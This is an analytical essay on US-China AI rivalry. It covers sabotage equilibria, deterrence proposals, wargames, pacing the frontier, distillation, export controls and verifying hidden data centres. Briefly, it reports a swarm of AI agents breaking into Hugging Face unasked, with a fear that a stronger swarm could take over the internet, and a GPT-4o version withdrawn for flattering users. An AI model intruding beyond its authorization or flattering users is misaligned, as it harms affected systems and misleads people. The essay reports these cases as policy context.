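In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) used game theory to examine whether the United States and China would settle into sabotaging each other. Root started from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Root found that mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing only its own policy.

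Invented payoffs show the structure. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

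Root then added repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition made competition and instability worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish betrayal. In the table's game, each side can threaten to sabotage forever after the first betrayal, and cooperation then holds if both think there is at least a 50% chance of another round. A weapon that might end the contest lowers that chance, which weakens the threat of future punishment. Fear of a decisive breakthrough could in this way undermine restraint before anyone has made one.

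Cooperation became possible when Root included cumulative shared dangers, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the invented game, if each side's sabotage also does damage d to both, perhaps by making laboratories more secretive and careless, cooperation is the better choice whatever the rival does once d exceeds 1. As in the safety models, a shared danger restrains a state only if the state thinks its own restraint will reduce that danger. Root's game supports cooperation against proliferation more than an end to the race, because both states benefit from keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

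### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think a standing threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

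Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. They could begin by covertly sabotaging training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and conclude that other powers could not let a rival gain such a lead. A rival would have reason to act even if it trusted the leader's intentions, because the leader might lose control of its own AI. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. The proposal also calls for keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists, and for staying competitive.

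*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that critics often conflate: that this kind of deterrence will arise, and that governments should try to bring it about. Someone could accept that such a standoff is coming and still think it dangerous to encourage. The first claim holds only if China would sabotage American projects when it would otherwise be disempowered, and the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. If each step had a 70% chance, both would happen only about half the time.

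RAND strategist Michael Mazarr makes the fullest case against relying on attacks to stop a rival's breakthrough in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which builds on an earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). These critics doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack meant to stop it. That possibility gives each side a reason to rush the last stage of development and hide it.

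Mazarr also thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards. Cold War stability came from each side's secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack, which made a first strike futile. MAIM would depend on keeping first strikes possible. The analogy also fits poorly because a sabotaged project can recover, while retaliation can't bring back a destroyed city.

Critics mainly object that nobody knows what would count as crossing the line. Instruments can detect a nuclear test, but AGI has no agreed definition and progress toward it comes in many steps. Rehman and colleagues feared that constant scrutiny of ambiguous signs would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

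Errors in estimating a rival's lead could trigger sabotage by mistake. Suppose Beijing would sabotage American laboratories if it believed they were at least 12 months ahead. Suppose also that the true lead is seven months and that Chinese estimates have a standard deviation of five months. Each estimate then has a 16% chance of wrongly putting the lead at 12 months or more. If Beijing reviewed the evidence five times and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 58%. Real errors would repeat from one review to the next, which would lower that chance, but a persistent bias could cause a false alarm at every review. If the true lead were 17 months, each estimate would have a 16% chance of wrongly putting it below 12.

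Defenders of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence also works without precise red lines. Mueller, though a critic, partly supports them by arguing that a state announcing an exact line lets its opponent go right up to it, while a vaguer threat may keep the opponent further away. But vague threats work when both sides can at least recognize an attack. With AI, the uncertainty is about whether anything threatening has happened at all, and each side would know much less about the other's laboratories than about its own.

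A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter sabotage either. Mueller and colleagues compare the state that is losing the race to a chess player who gladly trades a rook for the opponent's queen. If both countries lost half of their best data centers, the leader would lose more. Threats that go beyond AI might deter better, but the other side may doubt that anyone would carry them out over a damaged training run.

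### Preparing to stop or steal AGI

The most detailed recent advice to Washington, from CNAS, comes close to planning for such cases. It divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then one has it and the other doesn't, and finally both have it. A state that sees its rival on the cusp can still try to prevent a monopoly, but once the rival has AGI, it can only try to limit the monopoly or end it.

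A surprise Chinese breakthrough would move the United States without warning from a phase in which both countries are pursuing AGI to one in which China has a monopoly on it. American leaders would then have to decide, possibly within weeks, whether the breakthrough was real, whether it would last and whether China had begun to use it. CNAS acknowledges that AGI may arrive without anyone noticing, in which case a president might never know which phase the country was in.

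CNAS therefore advises Washington to hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to block a Chinese AGI program. The exercise would not commit Washington to an attack and, if run well, might show that no available attack would work. But Global Times used CNAS's discussion of strikes as evidence of American hostility. CNAS also recommends developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. Without it, an exercise would have to assume how advanced the Chinese program is, which is the hardest fact to establish.

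The recommended preparations to copy or steal AGI may be less dangerous than a strike. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, a rival's breakthrough gives less reason for war if the rival's advantage won't last, and theft is one way to shorten that advantage. But a state that feared theft might cut its laboratories off from the world, and other states would then know even less about its progress. The strike and theft proposals are both contingency plans, and CNAS also recommends talks with China, with AGI on the agenda.

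### What the simulations found

RAND has tested how Americans might react to such news. In its Day After AGI exercises, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, fictional staff present options, and the group recommends a course of action. Girven of RAND says the series provides structured feedback for a field of policy that is "still largely speculative". Its scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency.

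The scenario closest to a Chinese breakthrough is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the first of its two turns, participants learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, they heard that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that the company wanted direct government support.

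The participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's 12-month timetable and the American company's request were true. The participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Their views on this largely determined how seriously they took options that might speed up American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favored an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

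Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who put safety first were prepared to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Many participants also recommended less dramatic measures, such as increasing investment, loosening energy rules, and giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data.

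Although all the participants in a run had the same briefing, their recommendations differed according to what they thought AGI was and how much time they thought they had left, which the briefing could not settle. Better intelligence on the Chinese program would have helped them estimate the time left, but it would not have resolved their disagreement over what AGI would be worth.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a simulation involving 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, with teams playing the rival countries. An hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are. The export ban had brought the players close to a war between nuclear powers.

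The game showed that a group of informed people would choose a total chip ban under pressure, and that they may not have thought enough about Taiwan. But the moderator introduced the increased risk of invasion, so the game is not evidence of how Beijing would react. Two Moonshots has a similar limit because its Chinese program was scripted. Participants played American officials, so no Chinese player could reveal that the program was a bluff, offer a deal or misread the American response.

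Role-play is good for finding out which facts officials would ask for, which disagreements would slow them down and which options they would overlook. It can't give the probability of an attack. Players know that nobody will die, and most have never had to make such a decision. The samples are also tiny. If a scenario were run six times and no group chose to attack, the true rate of attack in that scenario could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Designers also tend to pick the crises that interest them, and a game about a breakthrough can't show whether the breakthrough is likely.

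### Why nuclear weapons may still prevent a war

The strongest reason to expect no major war comes from Fearon, writing 30 years after his article on bargaining. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to make a state that can destroy some of its enemy's cities very dangerous to invade, however strong the enemy's economy or army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has had little success in coercing it.

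To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defense. Destroying the weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, with thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. An attack with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. Raising the chance to 99.9% would still leave a one-in-ten risk that at least one survived. The rival could also add decoys and move its weapons at random, which AGI couldn't predict.

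Defense is no easier, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and cheap decoys multiply the targets. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country or an underwater drone near a port. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defenses. Fearon can imagine AGI abilities that would change his mind, such as reliable mind control over a rival's leaders, but he points out that making policy becomes impossible if analysts can assume AGI has any power they like.

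In terms of the earlier inequality, nuclear weapons both make an attack more dangerous for the attacker and limit how much a state can lose by falling behind. China would still have its arsenal after an American breakthrough to superintelligence, so the breakthrough would probably reduce China's influence without leaving it at America's mercy. If Chinese leaders see it this way, they have much less reason to attack beforehand. The same applies to an American president who fears a Chinese breakthrough.

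Fearon's argument is weaker for attacks that fall short of conquest. He accepts that AI its enemy lacks could help a state disable the enemy's communications and seize disputed territory, most obviously Taiwan, at least until the enemy adapted. He also expects states to respond to better first-strike technology with new weapons and risky changes to their nuclear forces. He writes mainly about invasion and coercion, but a preventive attack on AI might be a cyberattack that nobody would answer with nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks there is certainly some threshold below which a limited or ambiguous attack carries little nuclear risk, though nobody can know in advance where it lies.

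Mueller adds that decisions depend on beliefs. He lists four powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: irresistible offensive weapons, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that could reprogram a rival's politics. Even if all four are fantasies, leaders who believe a rival is about to acquire them might act. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel something similar. But he also notes that leaders usually avoid wars they know to be very risky, so a mistaken fear would have to persist through much reconsideration before it led to war.

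### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the ways to avert preventive attacks into three approaches. Each has a drawback:

| Approach | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Harden data centers, hide or duplicate them, strike the attacker's weapons | Expensive, leaves weak points, and strikes may start a war |
| Threaten and respond | Promise retaliation | Hard to believe after a small attack, and useless if nobody knows who did it |
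| Reassure and reward | Share technology, explain plans openly, leave some facilities vulnerable | Helps the rival advance, and suspicious rivals may not believe it |

A country can't do everything on this list at once. Hardening its data centers protects them, but under MAIM it would also remove a rival's assurance that the rival could stop a dangerous project. Putting data centers near cities makes an attack look more likely to escalate, which may deter it, but exposes civilians if deterrence fails. Mueller prefers measures that help with one approach without harming another. For instance, being able to trace a covert attack to its source makes a state's retaliation more believable without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

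With David Frelinger, also of RAND, he has developed this into a strategy called AGI Rideout. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-based weapons quickly. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable because each side made sure that enough of its forces would survive a first strike. It aims to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, and doesn't require the United States to win the race or slow it down.

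Rideout uses the uncertainty well to argue for resilience. MAIM works only if a country can see its rival's progress clearly enough to act in time, while resilience protects a country even if it has overestimated or underestimated the rival's program. Successful resilience would also directly reduce fear, because a state that expects to survive a breakthrough has less to gain by attacking first. But nobody knows which AI weapons to prepare for, and a rival may mistake a country's new defenses for preparations for an attack.

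Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is close to Rideout. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and prepare their societies for AI-driven disasters. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, with no single moment when one side could seize control. If he is right, both governments will have time to adapt. If research speeds up sharply instead, the promises will run into the commitment problem Fearon described in 1995, and both countries will have to rely mostly on resilience.

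Mueller's least demanding recommendation is that the leading country stop overselling AGI's military power to a nervous rival. He doubts that Washington could do this even if it wanted to, because the government's statements get much less attention than those of AI companies, which attract investors by predicting the kind of breakthrough that would frighten Beijing.

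## Whether the leader can afford to slow down

A country that fears an AI race can also slow down its own laboratories. Some people called for a pause as early as 2023. Dario Amodei thought this made little sense then, because studying the weak models of the time would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026, he had two reasons to think differently (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

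Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they had. Anthropic has already promised to let such evaluators in. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

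### How the lead becomes a limit

An agreement among companies in democracies would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue at full speed, so Amodei argues that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. Under that rule, a seven-month lead is too short for democracies to slow down by the year or two that Amodei wants, even if everyone knew the lead exactly. Slowing down that much would require a larger lead or a slowdown in China too.

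Uncertainty makes the limit tighter. With the same bell curve of errors as before, an official who accepts a 5% chance that China will be ahead after the slowdown can give up at most

estimated lead − 1.64 × standard deviation

| Standard deviation | Slowdown allowed by a 7-month lead | By a 9-month lead | By a 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 months | None | 1 month | 5 months |
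| 7 months | None | None | 1.5 months |

The worse an official's information about the lead, the stronger the case for not slowing down at all. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down, without calculating whether the lead was large enough to allow it, because the United States must not lose that lead and "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei proposes making the lead as large as possible first, but Qian warns that "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulation as long as nobody sets a target for the lead.

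The rule assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their present speed if American ones slowed down. Whether they could depends on how much of their progress comes from their own work.

### What makes up the American lead

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, based its estimate of the American lead on computing power. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then used the little evidence there is, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI measured.

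80,000 Hours reports that distillation helps Chinese laboratories about as much as having four times as many chips. IFP's figures fit together if every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each one is worth 3.25 months, and a fourfold increase is worth 6.5:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

Other analysts give smaller ratios. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national ratio at nine to one, but gives one leading American laboratory only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Dan Wang's figure is about seven, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older forecast, put it at five. IFP's conversion turns these ratios into quite different leads:

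| Estimate | Ratio of computing power | Lead that computing power alone would give |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, leading laboratories | 16 | 13 months |
| Parrack, whole countries | 9 | 10 months |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 | 9 months |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 7.5 months |
| Parrack, one laboratory against another | 3.5 | 6 months |

If 3.5 is the right ratio, computing power accounts for a six-month lead, with nothing left to attribute to distillation. ChinaTalk also adds two months to the measured gap to account for models that American companies have not released. If the true gap is nine months and IFP's estimate of 13 months is right, borrowing from American work recovers only four months.

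It is also uncertain how many months of lead an advantage in chips gives. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that the computing power needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. An earlier study, which covered only pre-training up to 2023, found a factor of about three. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would need 8 months to match a given model at the fastest of these rates, 12 months at the 16-fold rate, and two and a half years at the slowest. Growth in its own chip supply would shorten all three times. The faster rates probably already include some gains from distillation, so they are a poor guide to how quickly China would catch up without it.

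### How much Chinese laboratories borrow

A developer distills a model by collecting its answers to many questions, along with any visible reasoning. The skills in those answers often come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. This training uses a lot of computing power, and copying the results uses much less. The American model also generates its answers on American chips, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work, as CNAS (2026) points out. Once one Chinese company has absorbed the skills, others can distill them from its model.

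Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a weak model has a lot to learn from a much stronger one, whereas Moonshot's best model is only months behind the models it learns from. If IFP relied heavily on experiments like this one, its figure of 6.5 months may be too high for laboratories near the frontier.

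Saif Khan, who advises slowing Chinese AI through chip controls, told the same newspaper that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan also co-wrote IFP's work on pacing, so this is probably not a separate estimate. The blogger Beren writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distillation gives a model a good start in learning to reason but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. A War on the Rocks article (2026) makes much the same argument and attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. It predicts that ending distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

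Laboratories that wait can also get the same training for a fraction of the money, because the specialized data and training tasks that American laboratories buy at high prices often sell for much less some months later, ChinaTalk notes. Knowing that something works also helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months although little information was public. American companies cannot prevent this kind of imitation by hiding their models' answers.

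The evidence supports a moderate version of IFP's claim. Without American work to build on, Chinese laboratories would probably fall further behind, perhaps by four to seven months, but they would keep advancing.

### Limits on chips and automated research

A government could limit how much computing power laboratories use to develop new models, or how far they let AI do the research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up part of the American lead without losing it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a laboratory that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress. IFP's conversion gives these leads:

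| Share of computing power that American laboratories keep for development | Lead if distillation continues | Lead if its benefit falls by half | Lead with no distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Half | 3 months | 6.5 months | 10 months |
| A quarter | None | 3 months | 6.5 months |

The lead would shrink to these levels gradually, as new models replaced the present ones. If the leader gave up half its chips but also halved the benefit of distillation, the two effects on its lead would cancel out. If IFP's ratio of 16 holds, a country that could block most distillation could give up three-quarters of its development chips and still lead by half a year. With a ratio of 3.5, the same cut would leave each American laboratory with fewer development chips than its Chinese rival.

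Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by looking at speed. At equal capability, 3.5 times the computing power might make research about 1.9 times as fast. A leading American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with less than a third of its computing power, and use the rest for safety and for security against spies. Parrack suggests something less drastic, such as spending twice as much on research as China does.

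Parrack also doubts that rushing is faster overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company over one summer, and accidents can also happen at a slower pace.

If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the American lead should now be growing. A limit on automated research that brought Anthropic back to its old speed would stop that growth, but it would shorten the lead only if Chinese laboratories had also begun to accelerate. If they doubled their speed, the United States would have about seven months to notice and lift the limit before they caught up.

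IFP's own researchers want to prepare for pacing without committing to it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government define in advance when automated research becomes seriously dangerous. Once a company crossed that threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more quickly. The researchers are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and IFP's report says the decision to slow down is not one to take lightly.

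### Models held back before release

American companies could also keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before, but U.S. regulation seems to be moving in this direction. Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from each new model, so the true gap might stay the same or grow.

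The published gap would shrink, however. Suppose the Americans are now nine months ahead, two of them hidden because the newest models are not public, and add six months to their release delays. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American releases, they fall back toward the 13 months that IFP would expect of them without distillation. If they don't depend on them at all, they stay nine months behind:

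| | Today | Longer delays, Chinese laboratories dependent | Longer delays, Chinese laboratories independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | 9 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| American release delay | 2 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Gap that outsiders would measure | 7 months | 5 months | 1 month |

An official who saw only public scores would think that the delays had shortened the United States' lead by two to six months, when they had not shortened it at all. Pressure to abandon the policy would be strong, and only someone with access to unreleased models could show that the lead had not shrunk.

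The delays would also mean that American businesses get each model six months later, which matters if wide use is the greater advantage. The laboratories would lose sales, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of that money would go to Chinese competitors.

### What companies and governments have tried

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The small effect is not surprising, because one company put off one training run while its competitors carried on.

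The estimate shows that Amodei's limit applies to lost progress, which can be much smaller than the calendar delay. A leader seven months ahead could have many delays like Anthropic's and stay ahead, but those delays would add very little time for safety research, nowhere near a year.

Washington has meanwhile tried to extend its lead. Export controls have kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China since 2019 and high-speed memory since December 2024. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Even so, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, smuggle some, and rent most of the rest abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers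 and fly home with it.

Enforcement seems to work where governments attempt it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. After the November rule on renting, Tom's Hardware reported that data centers in the region had spare computing power, which suggests that Chinese customers had left. Losing those servers would also explain why Z.ai's releases slipped and why Moonshot feared longer gaps between its own.

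By IFP's conversion, China would fall about five months further behind if it lost two-thirds of its computing power. The rule can't take away chips already in China, so its effect should be smaller. China could also replace some of the lost computing power with its own chips, but those are much weaker. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

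The campaign against distillation began in earnest in April, when a House committee advanced a bill to list and sanction companies that extract American models' abilities and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation on an industrial scale. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu that month (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Beijing has promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses the accusations to contain China (Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)).

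The companies have probably achieved more. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It now hides its models' full reasoning, looks for signs of copying, and charges for suspicious requests even when the model refuses them. Early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though they might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new defenses.

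### What would prove the argument wrong

The argument that the leader can slow down without losing its lead assumes that Chinese laboratories need American models, and the new defenses against distillation now provide a test of that assumption. If distillers lose most of their data and the gap is still about seven months in late 2027, Chinese progress was more independent of American models than IFP thought. A wider gap would be harder to interpret because limits on rented chips took effect only weeks after the defenses, so analysts would not know which had slowed China.

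Some Chinese companies already want to do without American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake anyone (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*). If ByteDance succeeds without distillation, a slower American frontier would not slow it. American defenses against distillation could force other Chinese laboratories to give it up too, so a measure that widens the American lead in 2027 might make China harder to hold back later.

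Evasion is the more immediate problem. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through servers abroad, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning protects coding skills least, because customers still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude were largely about software. Companies evade chip controls too. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

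Theft could end the American lead fastest. Parrack calls a lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying a model or the methods behind it, and notes that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. Parrack sees this as a reason to slow down, since better security takes time. But longer release delays would give China more to gain from theft, because each new model would sit on company servers for months while still 9 to 13 months ahead of anything in China.

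## Whether better information would lower the risk

Much of the fear in Washington and Beijing comes from what each government can't see, such as unreleased models, hidden chips and the other side's intentions. Better information might therefore make the race safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both want more openness about AI, but they disagree about whether moving faster would help or hurt.

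### Kreps against Brundage

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When a state arms itself for defense, rivals who can't tell its purpose assume the worst and arm in turn. AI makes this worse because much of its progress is in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can't count the way they count missiles. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that reaching AGI sooner would shorten the similar period of uncertainty over AI. She also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

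Kreps's argument assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long ambiguous period to shorten. It also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the scale of training and companies' disclosures.

Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, so haste mostly reduces the time for precautions. As evidence, Brundage notes that companies used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often got days or weeks. Better procedures explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, fewer known faults should have reached the public, and OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The safety policies of OpenAI,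 Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did.

Progress since then fits Brundage's timetable better. Kreps's argument also requires speed and openness to go together, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that they may not, because a laboratory's secrets become more valuable as it moves faster. As its research sped up, the company kept most of METR's best evidence out of the public report to avoid helping competitors.

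### What a clearer view would change

Openness reassures a rival only if the facts are reassuring. In the race models, a state that learns its rival is close cuts back on safety, and in highly decisive races this can make public information more dangerous than secrecy. Most known errors in the benchmarks make the American lead look shorter than it is, so an accurate figure would probably calm Washington. But Beijing would also learn that China is further behind than the published scores suggest, and a trailing state that expects to lose may take greater risks.

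Monitoring has a similar limit. Suppose American officials see a 3% chance that a secret Chinese project has caught up. Their monitoring would detect such a project 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none:

| Result of monitoring | How often it happens | Chance of a secret project afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 93% | 0.6% |
| Alarm | 7% | 33% |
| Alarm, and a second independent check agrees | 2% | 89% |
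| Alarm, but the second check finds nothing | 5% | 9% |

The chances still average 3%, and monitoring lowers that average only if it deters the project. Otherwise it replaces constant mild worry with long periods of calm and occasional serious alarms, two-thirds of them false. A government that acted on the first alarm could be more dangerous than one with no monitoring, so governments need several monitoring methods that fail for different reasons.

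### Spies and satellites

Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and listen to whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate human sources as highly feasible and usable within a year. Human sources can explain what a project is for, which photographs can't show. But they can lie, and a small project has few people to recruit.

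*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest data center satellites can practically detect uses about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of AI computing power. A data center of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

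Those figures assume that nobody is hiding the building. If a state tried, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run 100,000 chips on the seabed but would struggle to repair them there. Chips would be easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building, where trucks and workers attract no attention. Electricity records would help expose such a site, unless it generated its own power or replaced another heavy user. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter.

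How much a hidden site matters depends on what it could do. Four proposed agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training achieves 40% of that, a hidden site would reach those limits in:

| Size of site | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

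Satellites can therefore make a very large secret training run unlikely, but they can't enforce the strictest limits. They will also become less useful as matching a given capability takes fewer chips. If the computing power needed falls 16-fold a year, the low end of one recent estimate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 6,000 next year. This is a bigger problem for an agreement that bans a capability than for a government that only wants to know whether its rival has overtaken it, because overtaking the frontier will still take a lot of computing power.

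### Counting chips

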